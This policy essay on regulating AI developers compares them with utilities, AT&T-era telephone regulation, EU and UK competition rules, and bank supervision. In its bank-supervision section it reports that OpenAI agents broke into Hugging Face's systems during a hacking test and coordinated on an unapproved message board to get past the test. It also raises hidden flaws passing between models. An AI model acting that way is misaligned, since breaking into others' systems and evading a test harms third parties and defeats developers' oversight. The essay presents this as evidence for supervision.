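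Competition improved efficiency even with few sellers, but ending regulation was not enough to bring low prices. The reform also showed that one industry can have both a regulated layer and a competitive one. Most scholars who want utility rules for AI now think of the AI industry this way.

### Sitaraman's case

In his October 2026 essay, Sitaraman calls the field "networks, platforms, and utilities" law. The firms it covers typically sell services that other businesses need as inputs. He adds that services are not tradable, which gives the seller power over its customers. A steelmaker that refuses to supply a factory can't easily stop other customers from reselling steel to it, but a railway can keep a shipper off its trains.

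The typical firm also faces weak competition. One or a few suppliers may be able to serve the market most cheaply, but Sitaraman also includes "functional monopolies", where customers have a choice in theory but are stuck with one supplier in practice. Cloud customers, for example, rarely change provider. Another sign is that firms in the same layer have to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

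For Sitaraman, the goals of utility law include providing good service at a low price, preventing ruinous price wars and favouritism between customers, and protecting democracy from oligarchy. Many of the beneficiaries are businesses, which he thinks explains why some people describe the field as a cure for monopoly and others as regulatory capture.

He therefore rejects a single blueprint for AI and asks which layers warrant regulation and which tools suit each one. Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania had taken up the same questions in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which used the same four layers as the later FTC report. They warned that concentration could hold back investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security. They proposed tools including structural separation, non-discrimination rules, interoperability (making competing services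 work together) and public options (services the government itself provides).

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) traces concentration to the technology's structure and finds it both within and across layers of the AI industry. This is a stronger claim than that today's leaders happened to win, and it supports rules that apply before anyone has proved an abuse. The argument also doesn't depend on a natural monopoly, because a cloud company with two strong competitors can still favour its own models over those of a developer that rents its machines.

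Later work from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research centre that Sitaraman directs, assigns tools to particular layers. Its *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises Asad Ramzanali's 2025 plan for the cloud, which combines structural separation, neutrality between customers, interoperability and designation as critical infrastructure. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan recommended a neutrality rule for models. The centre's *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress create a public option by turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud if the investment boom collapses.

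Focusing on the cloud fits the evidence better than treating every AI company alike. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the cloud raises more immediate economic concerns than chips, though chips dominate public debate, because three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud market and are expanding into the layers above it. The paper recommends starting with interoperability and non-discrimination requirements, and using separation if necessary.

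In *A critique of the call for public AI*, supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2024) criticised an earlier Vanderbilt paper that paired public AI with utility-style regulation. He complained that most policy papers on the subject take the government's perspective and contain ideas about the industry that are already six months out of date. Outdated knowledge is a bigger problem for a price formula, which needs current figures for costs and equipment, than for a rule against favouritism, which can stay the same as the technology changes.

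### Chips, tokens and competitors

To apply the price formula to AI, a regulator would first have to estimate how long a chip lasts. For a power line with a forty-year life, a $100 million investment produces only $2.5 million of depreciation a year, while a 10 per cent return adds $10 million. Hearings about power lines therefore tend to concentrate on the return. For the computing provider, shortening the assumed life of its chips from five years to four raises allowed revenue from $50 million to $55 million, the same effect as raising the return from 10 to 15 per cent. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

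If the chips expected to last five years are obsolete after three, $40 million of their cost will not have been recovered. An electricity monopoly can ask its commission to let it recover such a loss from customers, as many did when states restructured their electricity markets. A cloud company whose customers can leave has no such recourse, so its shareholders absorb the loss. Rate-of-return regulation would shift part of the risk of the current building boom from investors to customers, and would reward companies for building more.

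Another obstacle is the unit of sale. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station, but tokens from different models are not equivalent. If a developer halves its price per token but its new model uses three times as many tokens to answer a question, the customer's bill rises by half. A commission could cap the price of a completed task instead, but it would have to judge whether two answers were equally good. A developer under a cap could also save money by giving customers a smaller model, much as some electricity distributors under incentive schemes spent less on reliability.

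Nobody could choose X with confidence either. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A cap that fell by 20 per cent a year would have had no effect, while one based on the fastest declines would have bankrupted the sellers of services whose prices were falling more slowly.

Competing suppliers reduce the need for price control and make it harder to apply. A cap above the price competitors charge has no effect. If the cap is below the price that balances supply and demand, customers want more computing than the company has, and somebody must decide who goes without. Entry certificates would be worse, since they would keep out new developers, whose competition now restrains prices.

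These objections are weaker for basic cloud computing, where an hour on a particular chip is a fairly standard unit and the CMA found lasting high returns. But the chips would still change faster than most commissions hold hearings.

### Serving customers who may be dangerous

When Altman spoke of selling AI on a meter, he added that people would "use it for whatever they want to use it for", according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. Power companies do sell electricity that way, seldom asking what customers plug in. But OpenAI's usage policies forbid, among other things, developing weapons and breaking into computer systems. Like its competitors, OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and closes the accounts of users who break its rules.

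Under a duty to serve, these refusals might not be allowed. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) bases its case partly on OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. That risk is a reason to regulate AI, but a price rule would not reduce it, and a duty to serve every customer could increase it.

The US government has also restricted access to AI models, which is the opposite of requiring open service. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to handle both safety testing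 and competition. Such an agency could at least keep a company from receiving conflicting orders about whether to serve a customer.

Older industries have faced milder versions of this conflict. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for chlorine shipments it wanted to refuse as too dangerous. The railway had to carry the gas under safety rules. Telephone companies must serve everyone too, but since 1961 federal law has required them to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies them in writing that a customer uses it for illegal gambling. The customer can contest the cutoff in court.

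In both cases a public authority set the limit, which spared the company from guessing at customers' motives. AI developers have to guess because the same request for code that exploits a weakness in a bank's software may come from the bank's own security staff or from a thief. Written notice from the police would usually arrive too late to prevent harm.

A workable duty to serve would need a broad exception for suspected misuse, which developers could easily abuse. A developer could, for example, cut off a competitor's product and cite safety as the reason. The regulator could require developers to give paying businesses an explanation and an appeal, and could inspect company records confidentially. But requiring a developer to publish exactly what triggers a refusal would also help people evade the controls.

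### Access rules without price control

Supporters of utility rules can accept much of this and still defend a narrower duty not to discriminate between customers. A regulator could enforce that duty without setting an asset base, a chip life or a value for X, because it would compare how a company treats different customers.

According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed rule would cover any developer that offers outsiders an API, the connection through which their software uses a model. The developer could not unreasonably discriminate between similarly situated users in access, delay, cost or quality. It could still choose its own price, and it could refuse suspected criminals if it applied the same standard to everyone.

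Their case study is Windsurf, a company whose programming assistant relied on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch in June 2025 that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Under a neutrality rule, cutting off a customer because a competitor might buy it would invite a complaint, though a shortage of computing power might be a good defence. A regulator would have to decide whether a company that a competitor may soon own is "similarly situated" to other customers, and whether Anthropic had rationed its computing power fairly.

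Requiring equal treatment among customers would also let a developer undercut all of them. Suppose it charges every outside company $10 for the model use behind a programming task, and sells the finished task through its own assistant for $9. The outside companies cannot compete, even though they all pay the same price. To stop this, a regulator would have to examine what the developer in effect charges its own assistant, which would require much of the accounting that the access rule was meant to avoid.

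Structural separation addresses the motive to harm rival assistants, because a company that owns no assistant gains nothing by doing so. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a version in December 2026 that would also require federal charters and safety testing. It would separate companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems, and she confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to give up one or the other, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). However, her proposal would not separate models from assistants, so a developer that rents all its computers could still sell both, and the $9 price would remain legal.

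## What does telephone and internet regulation show about opening a dominant network?

American regulators have tried most of the access and separation rules now proposed for AI, largely on AT&T. For most of the twentieth century, its Bell System owned the long-distance network, the great majority of local lines and the factories that made the telephones. Regulators tried several remedies to let other firms sell products and services that depended on AT&T's wires, with widely varying results.

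### A monopoly under supervision

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies opened. AT&T generally refused to connect its lines to theirs, so in many cities a shop that wanted to receive calls from everyone had to rent two telephones. Facing an antitrust case, AT&T agreed in 1913 to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. State commissions and, from 1934, the FCC came to accept one network per town, as long as it operated as a common carrier and regulators controlled its prices.

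Service spread under this bargain, and by 1980 about 93 per cent of American households had a telephone. But AT&T bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and forbade customers to attach anyone else's. Regulating the price of calls did not help inventors get better telephones onto the network.

### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to split off Western Electric. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T agreed to limit itself to regulated communications and to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without royalties.

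The decree freed 7,820 patents at once, so its effect could be measured. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often later patents cited each Bell patent, as a sign that inventors were building on it. It compared each one with other firms' patents of the same technology class, age and number of citations before the lawsuit. Growing interest in a field should have raised citations for both groups, so the researchers attributed the Bell patents' extra gain to the decree. Follow-on innovation rose by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small companies.

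None of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting gain only in other markets. This is probably because Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric, so a newcomer could use the patents to build a telephone exchange but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the ban on AT&T entering other industries may explain part of the gain there. Still, the study suggests that sharing technology doesn't help competitors much if the network's owner keeps control of the customers.

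### Outside devices and data services

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a cradle called the Carterfone that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so people in remote oil fields could take calls. AT&T's terms of service banned it. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network.

AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box from it to sit between the line and any outside device. In 1975 the FCC replaced this requirement with published technical standards, so AT&T no longer decided which devices were safe. This made the right to connect much more useful, because any manufacturer whose device met the standards could register and sell it. Cheap modems and fax machines followed.

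The FCC's *Computer Inquiries* dealt with companies that used telephone lines to sell data processing. In 1971 the FCC required telephone companies that entered this business to use a separate subsidiary. In 1980 it distinguished basic service, which carries information unchanged, from enhanced service, which stores or transforms it. Enhanced services stayed largely unregulated, but the owner of the lines had to sell basic transmission to competing data services on the same terms it gave its own. Early internet providers could therefore buy the lines they needed without AT&T having to approve their business.

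In 1986 the FCC decided that separate subsidiaries were too costly and that accounting and connection rules would be enough. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1990 because the agency had not shown that these rules would prevent a telephone company from using money from telephone customers to subsidise its data business.

### The break-up

By then AT&T no longer owned the local lines. The Justice Department had sued it again in 1974, accusing it of using the local networks to obstruct companies such as MCI, which sold long-distance calls but needed local lines to reach its customers. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses, and the local networks went to seven regional companies. These companies remained regulated monopolies, and the settlement barred them from selling most long-distance service.

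They also had to give every long-distance company an equal connection. MCI customers, who had previously dialled a dozen or so extra digits per call, could now choose MCI once and dial normally. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half in 1995. Innovation in telecommunications also rose this time. In a 2022 study of the break-up, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in the field increased by 19 per cent, driven by companies outside the former Bell System.

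The separation still needed constant supervision. Harold Greene, the judge who approved the settlement, spent more than a decade ruling on what the regional companies could sell. One of those companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### Leasing the network piece by piece

Congress tried to bring competition to local telephone service with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let competitors lease parts of the incumbent's network, such as the wire to a customer's house or the use of a switch, at a price based on cost.

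The FCC chose a method called *total element long-run incremental cost*, or TELRIC. It bases the price on what the part would cost in an efficient network built today with the best available technology, keeping only the locations of the existing exchanges. Suppose such a network would cost $8 million for 10,000 lines. At 15 per cent a year for depreciation and return, the capital costs $1.2 million. Maintenance adds $400,000 and a share of overheads $200,000, for a total of $1.8 million a year, or $15 a line per month. If the incumbent really spent $12 million on its network, the same calculation gives $20, so it receives $5 a month less for each leased line than the cost in its own accounts. The FCC reasoned that a competitive market wouldn't reimburse a company for old or wasteful equipment either.

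Incumbents fought this price in court and lost in 2002, when the Supreme Court upheld TELRIC. But they won the dispute over which parts of their networks they had to lease. The Act told the FCC to consider, for most parts, whether a competitor would be "impaired" without them. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's first list, which included nearly everything, in 1999 for ignoring that limit. A federal appeals court rejected a second version in 2002 and much of a third in 2004, after which the FCC stopped requiring incumbents to lease switches for ordinary household service. By then, competitors were serving about 17 million lines by leasing a complete service from the incumbent, a business that was no longer viable without the switches.

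It is hard to say whether the scheme would have succeeded if the courts had not intervened. Most lasting competition in American local service came from cable and mobile companies with their own networks. In Britain, where leasing survived, Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) found that the practice did not increase the number of broadband subscribers once the market matured, though it led to faster connections.

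### Net neutrality and two definitions

*Net neutrality* rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or charging websites for priority. The FCC's power to impose them depended on two definitions that Congress wrote into the 1996 Act, modelled on the distinction between basic and enhanced services. The Act applies common carriage to a "telecommunications service" but not to an "information service". A broadband provider carries data unchanged, but it also looks up web addresses and stores copies of popular pages, so lawyers could argue for either category.

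| FCC decision | Category chosen for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | The same court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

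The statutory definitions never changed during this time. The FCC reversed itself when control of the White House changed, and judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then interpreted the definitions itself and held that broadband is an information service. A future FCC cannot easily restore the rules unless Congress amends the law, but California's net neutrality statute remains in force.

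An American agency that tried to impose access duties on AI companies under an older statute would run the same risk. Congress could avoid most of that risk by writing the duty into law and naming the services it covers.

### The same remedies for AI

*Compulsory licensing* would achieve less than it did in 1956, because frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets and computing power. The nearest equivalent would be to make them publish their models' trained parameters. That would help competitors far more than a free patent, but nobody could recall the copies if a model proved dangerous.

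*Equal access* would require a cloud company to offer outside developers the same chips, on the same terms, as its own model teams. The rule would matter most during a shortage, when the company has to decide whose work waits. The 1984 settlement shows that such a rule can work when the regulator can observe the result. Anyone could count the extra digits an MCI customer had to dial, but a developer offered 10,000 chips in March instead of January can't easily tell whether its supplier favoured somebody else, so a regulator would need the supplier's allocation records.

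A regulator might have to set the price too. Under rate-of-return regulation, the computing provider with $100 million of five-year chips could charge $1.92 an hour for 25 million hours in its second year. If equivalent new chips now cost $60 million, TELRIC would allow $12 million for depreciation, $6 million for a 10 per cent return and $20 million for running costs, or $1.52 an hour. The provider would receive $10 million less that year than under rate-of-return regulation. A regulator could allow higher charges in the first year to cover the expected drop, as the FCC permitted in principle, but it would have to forecast chip prices.

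*Bans on self-preferencing* stop a company from favouring its own applications over those of rivals that depend on it. The history of the Carterfone suggests that companies will usually cite safety as their excuse for shutting rivals out. With AI the concern will often be genuine, since a badly made assistant that can read messages and make payments could do serious damage. In 1975 the FCC published a safety standard for telephone equipment and stopped letting the phone company decide whether its rivals' devices were safe to connect.

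*Portability* lets customers keep something valuable when they switch providers. Until 1993, an American business that switched toll-free providers lost its number. Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T cut its prices for toll-free service once customers could keep their numbers. Cloud customers would need to be able to move their data and programs, and users of AI assistants would need to be able to move their past conversations and saved preferences. A business that rents an AI model has less to move, but it must test its product again with the new model.

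*Structural separation* of clouds from models has the best support in the history of telephone regulation, because innovation in AT&T's own industry rose only after the company was broken up. Under such a rule, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The rule would also have to cover shareholdings, because otherwise Amazon could comply by closing its own model business while keeping its 14.6% stake in Anthropic.

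But the AI industry would lose more from separation than the telephone industry did. Google designs its chips and models together, and cloud companies have supplied much of the money for independent developers. The boundary between cloud services and AI models is also less stable than the one between local and long-distance calls, since a cloud company that sells ready-made AI tools is already partly in the model business. The Justice Department turned to separation after lighter remedies had failed for decades, while regulators have barely begun to try those remedies on AI.

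### What Europe and Britain have done

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. It normally applies to a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud providers had not been covered because they sell mostly to companies, which makes their individual users hard to count. But the law also allows the European Commission to designate a service after an investigation.

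On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the first cloud services to be covered. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites nearly two decades of market leadership and technical features that make switching difficult, and adds that heavy investment in AI reinforces both companies' positions. In its preliminary findings in June, the Commission had called their AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud. Both companies have six months to comply. Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that regulators had ignored the growing power of Google's cloud, according to Foo (2026) in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*.

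The practical effect may be modest at first. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*, identifies two duties that clearly fit cloud services. A gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between software services offered through its cloud, and it must let them move their data continuously and in real time. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But few of the DMA's other duties were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether they are adequate. The duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, so it does not plainly require Amazon to share scarce chips equally with developers that compete with its own models.

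The DMA has gone further with AI assistants on phones. In July 2026 the European Commission issued binding measures that require Google to let competing assistants respond to a spoken command and act inside other apps on Android, as Gemini can. Users should see the changes from July 2027. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also says that from January 2027 Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula.

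Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final Android decision for putting five of the twelve features it covers behind a certification scheme that Google runs. AT&T's protective box raised the same problem, and the FCC took seven years after the Carterfone decision to get rid of it.

As with net neutrality, whether the DMA covers independent AI developers depends on a definition. The law applies only to listed types of service, and the International Center for Law & Economics notes that a stand-alone AI service that fits none of them can fall outside it, however large the service becomes. In its April *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission concluded that the law needed no amendment, but promised to assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a type already on the list.

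ChatGPT might also qualify as a search engine under the DMA. On 31 August the Commission designated it as one under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and audits but doesn't give competitors access. The two laws define a search engine in nearly the same words, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put ChatGPT's search users at 159.1 million, well above the DMA's usual threshold.

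Britain's regime is more flexible. The CMA first decides whether a company has *strategic market status* in a particular activity, then writes conduct rules for that company alone. It gave Google and Apple this status in October 2025. In March 2026 it declined to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft should have it for their cloud services, although its own inquiry had recommended doing so. It instead accepted commitments on data-transfer fees and compatibility. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out that these are not binding, and Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* suggests that the CMA may be under-using its new powers.

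By October the CMA thought further action could improve customers' choice, and in November it asked developers about two kinds of software that can make leaving a cloud harder. It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the authority is looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at competitors to its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. A designation would not itself impose any rules, but would let the CMA write rules to stop Microsoft favouring Copilot.

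### Why a model is not a telephone network

A telephone is useful only if it reaches the people its owner wants to call. Suppose one network has 900,000 subscribers and a newcomer has 100,000. If the two aren't connected, the newcomer offers a ninth as many people to call, so it will struggle to win customers even if its service is better and cheaper. The newcomer can't connect unless the larger network agrees, and the larger network has a strong incentive to refuse because connecting would give up its advantage.

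An AI model can answer a question or write a program even if nobody else uses it. A company that loses access to Claude can rent a model from OpenAI or run an open-weight one, though switching usually requires some new testing and may give slightly worse results. The case for forcing developers to share is therefore much weaker than it was for AT&T, unless one model becomes much better than the rest.

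Delays in court would also do more harm to a rule on access to AI models than to one on telephone lines. A copper wire laid in 1970 was still the only line into many houses in 1996, so an access rule could be useful even after eight years of litigation. Few people would want access to a particular AI model after that long.

The analogy works better where AI companies need an older network to reach users. The Commission has opened an antitrust case over Meta's policy of excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in April 2026 it sent Meta new charges that could lead to temporary access while the case continues. An excluded developer can train another model, but it can't persuade all of WhatsApp's users to switch to another messaging service.

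## Could AI developers be supervised from the inside, as large banks are?

Telephone regulators dealt mostly with how AT&T treated its customers and competitors. Bank regulators also inspect how a bank runs its own affairs, and they do this all year, whether or not the bank has a new product to sell. Bank runs give little warning, and by the time outsiders can see that a bank is in trouble, depositors are already leaving. This continuous inspection of a financial firm's soundness, called *prudential supervision*, appeals to people who worry about AI because a developer can cause harm with a model it has never released.

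### From charter to closure

An American bank needs a *charter*, a licence from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. The founders must show that they have competent managers, a believable business plan and enough capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). Nearly every bank also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which reviews the applicant separately. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some of the banks themselves.

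Banks file a public report on their loans, losses, deposits and capital every three months. Examiners visit small, healthy banks every 18 months and most others every year. The OCC keeps resident examiners at the largest banks, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking companies. These examiners question managers and read internal risk reports, some of them daily. A typical question, according to a 2015 account by Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the New York Fed, is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Examiners mostly judge whether the bank has a sound way of controlling its risks, and leave the choice of borrowers to the bank.

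After an examination, the bank receives a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component, then set the overall rating by judgement instead of averaging. The bank is not allowed to publish its rating, but a bad one raises the price of its deposit insurance and makes it harder to get permission for a merger.

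Enforcement also starts in private. Examiners write warnings called *matters requiring attention* and set deadlines for fixing the problems. If the bank does too little, its regulator can negotiate a private agreement, issue a public order with legal force, fine the bank, remove its managers or limit its growth. When a bank's capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, federal law gives the regulator 90 days to close it or justify another course of action. If the bank is closed, the FDIC usually sells its deposits to a healthier bank, often over a weekend.

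### Seven years without growth

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, less than its revenue on an average day.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The bank could still lend and take deposits, but it had to shrink one business to expand another. The limit stayed until June 2025, and by then JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

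Unlike the fine, the cap cost the bank more the longer it delayed fixing its problems, and customers kept their accounts. But the cap also limited the bank's ability to serve the public, and in April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to loosen it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Because examiners' findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the cap lasted seven years because the bank was slow to improve or because the Federal Reserve was slow to accept the improvements.

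Resident examiners had not prevented the scandal. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiners raised the matter with a senior manager but did not investigate the cause.

### Do examiners make banks safer?

Regulators send more examiners to banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would be misleading. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, each of which pays special attention to its largest banking companies. A company that ranks near the top in Kansas City might rank far down in New York. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, a company among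 the five largest in its district received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than one of similar size outside the top five.

Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked companies, which were closely supervised, with similar ones elsewhere. The closely supervised companies made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns, yet they grew as fast and earned as much. Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) added that the differences appear mainly in recessions, so someone who studied only calm years might have concluded that the examiners were achieving little.

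The leading bank in a district may be more cautious for other reasons, such as its local reputation. It may also have more influence over its examiners, which would make supervision look weaker than it is. The study compares more supervision with less, so it can't show what would happen without any.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested whether the choice of examiner matters. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examinations on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of examiner at the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed in states where the gap was wider. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The researchers found little evidence that state examiners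 were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its examiners had found many of its faults. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

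In late 2021, examiners listed six weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash, but still rated it satisfactory overall. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022 and began drafting a private agreement for the bank to fix its problems. They still hadn't delivered it by 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but admitted that its own examiners "did not take sufficient steps" to get the problems fixed. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

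Critics of bank supervision instead conclude from such cases that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and too little on the risks that make banks fail. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed reserving formal warnings mainly for practices likely to cause material financial harm. Both readings imply that sending more people into a company won't help much if they can't tell which faults are urgent, or if they hesitate to act on them.

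### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, looking for a way to get past the test.

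These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The agents were working on OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved. A regulator that first examined models when developers wanted to sell them would have had no part in deciding whether the test was safe to run.

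Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had made the general argument a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which contrasts banks with drug makers. A medicine that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a bank account can become unsafe overnight if the bank's controls fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI service is more like the account. Its safety depends on the developer continuing to watch for new attacks, guard its systems and vet its staff.

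Some of the dangers they list aren't tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model with that knowledge.

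Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company is easier to define in law than a dangerous model. Earlier bills defined such models by the amount of computing used to train them. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it worked longer on each answer. If the law instead covered only models with proven dangerous traits, developers would have a reason not to look for those traits. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

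That threshold would exempt the startups that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, says such rules would burden. It would also exempt a small group that spent little to make an open-weight model more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that entity-based regulation is the only kind AI needs, and they leave open what duties it should impose.

The argument for supervising AI developers from the inside has become stronger as developers use their own models to build new ones. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a model that writes training code or checks security has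 a hidden flaw, it could pass the flaw to its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either model.

VandeHei and Allen also reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a rule applied only at release, a developer could withhold such a model from the market and keep using it for its own research.

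### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation and suggested that the government have power to block training as well as releases.

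METR was the first to get this access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had six to eight times as many people working year-round on each of the largest banking companies.

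Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material.

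Bank examiners have a statutory right of access that a bank can't revoke, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also finds the comparison with bank regulators so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

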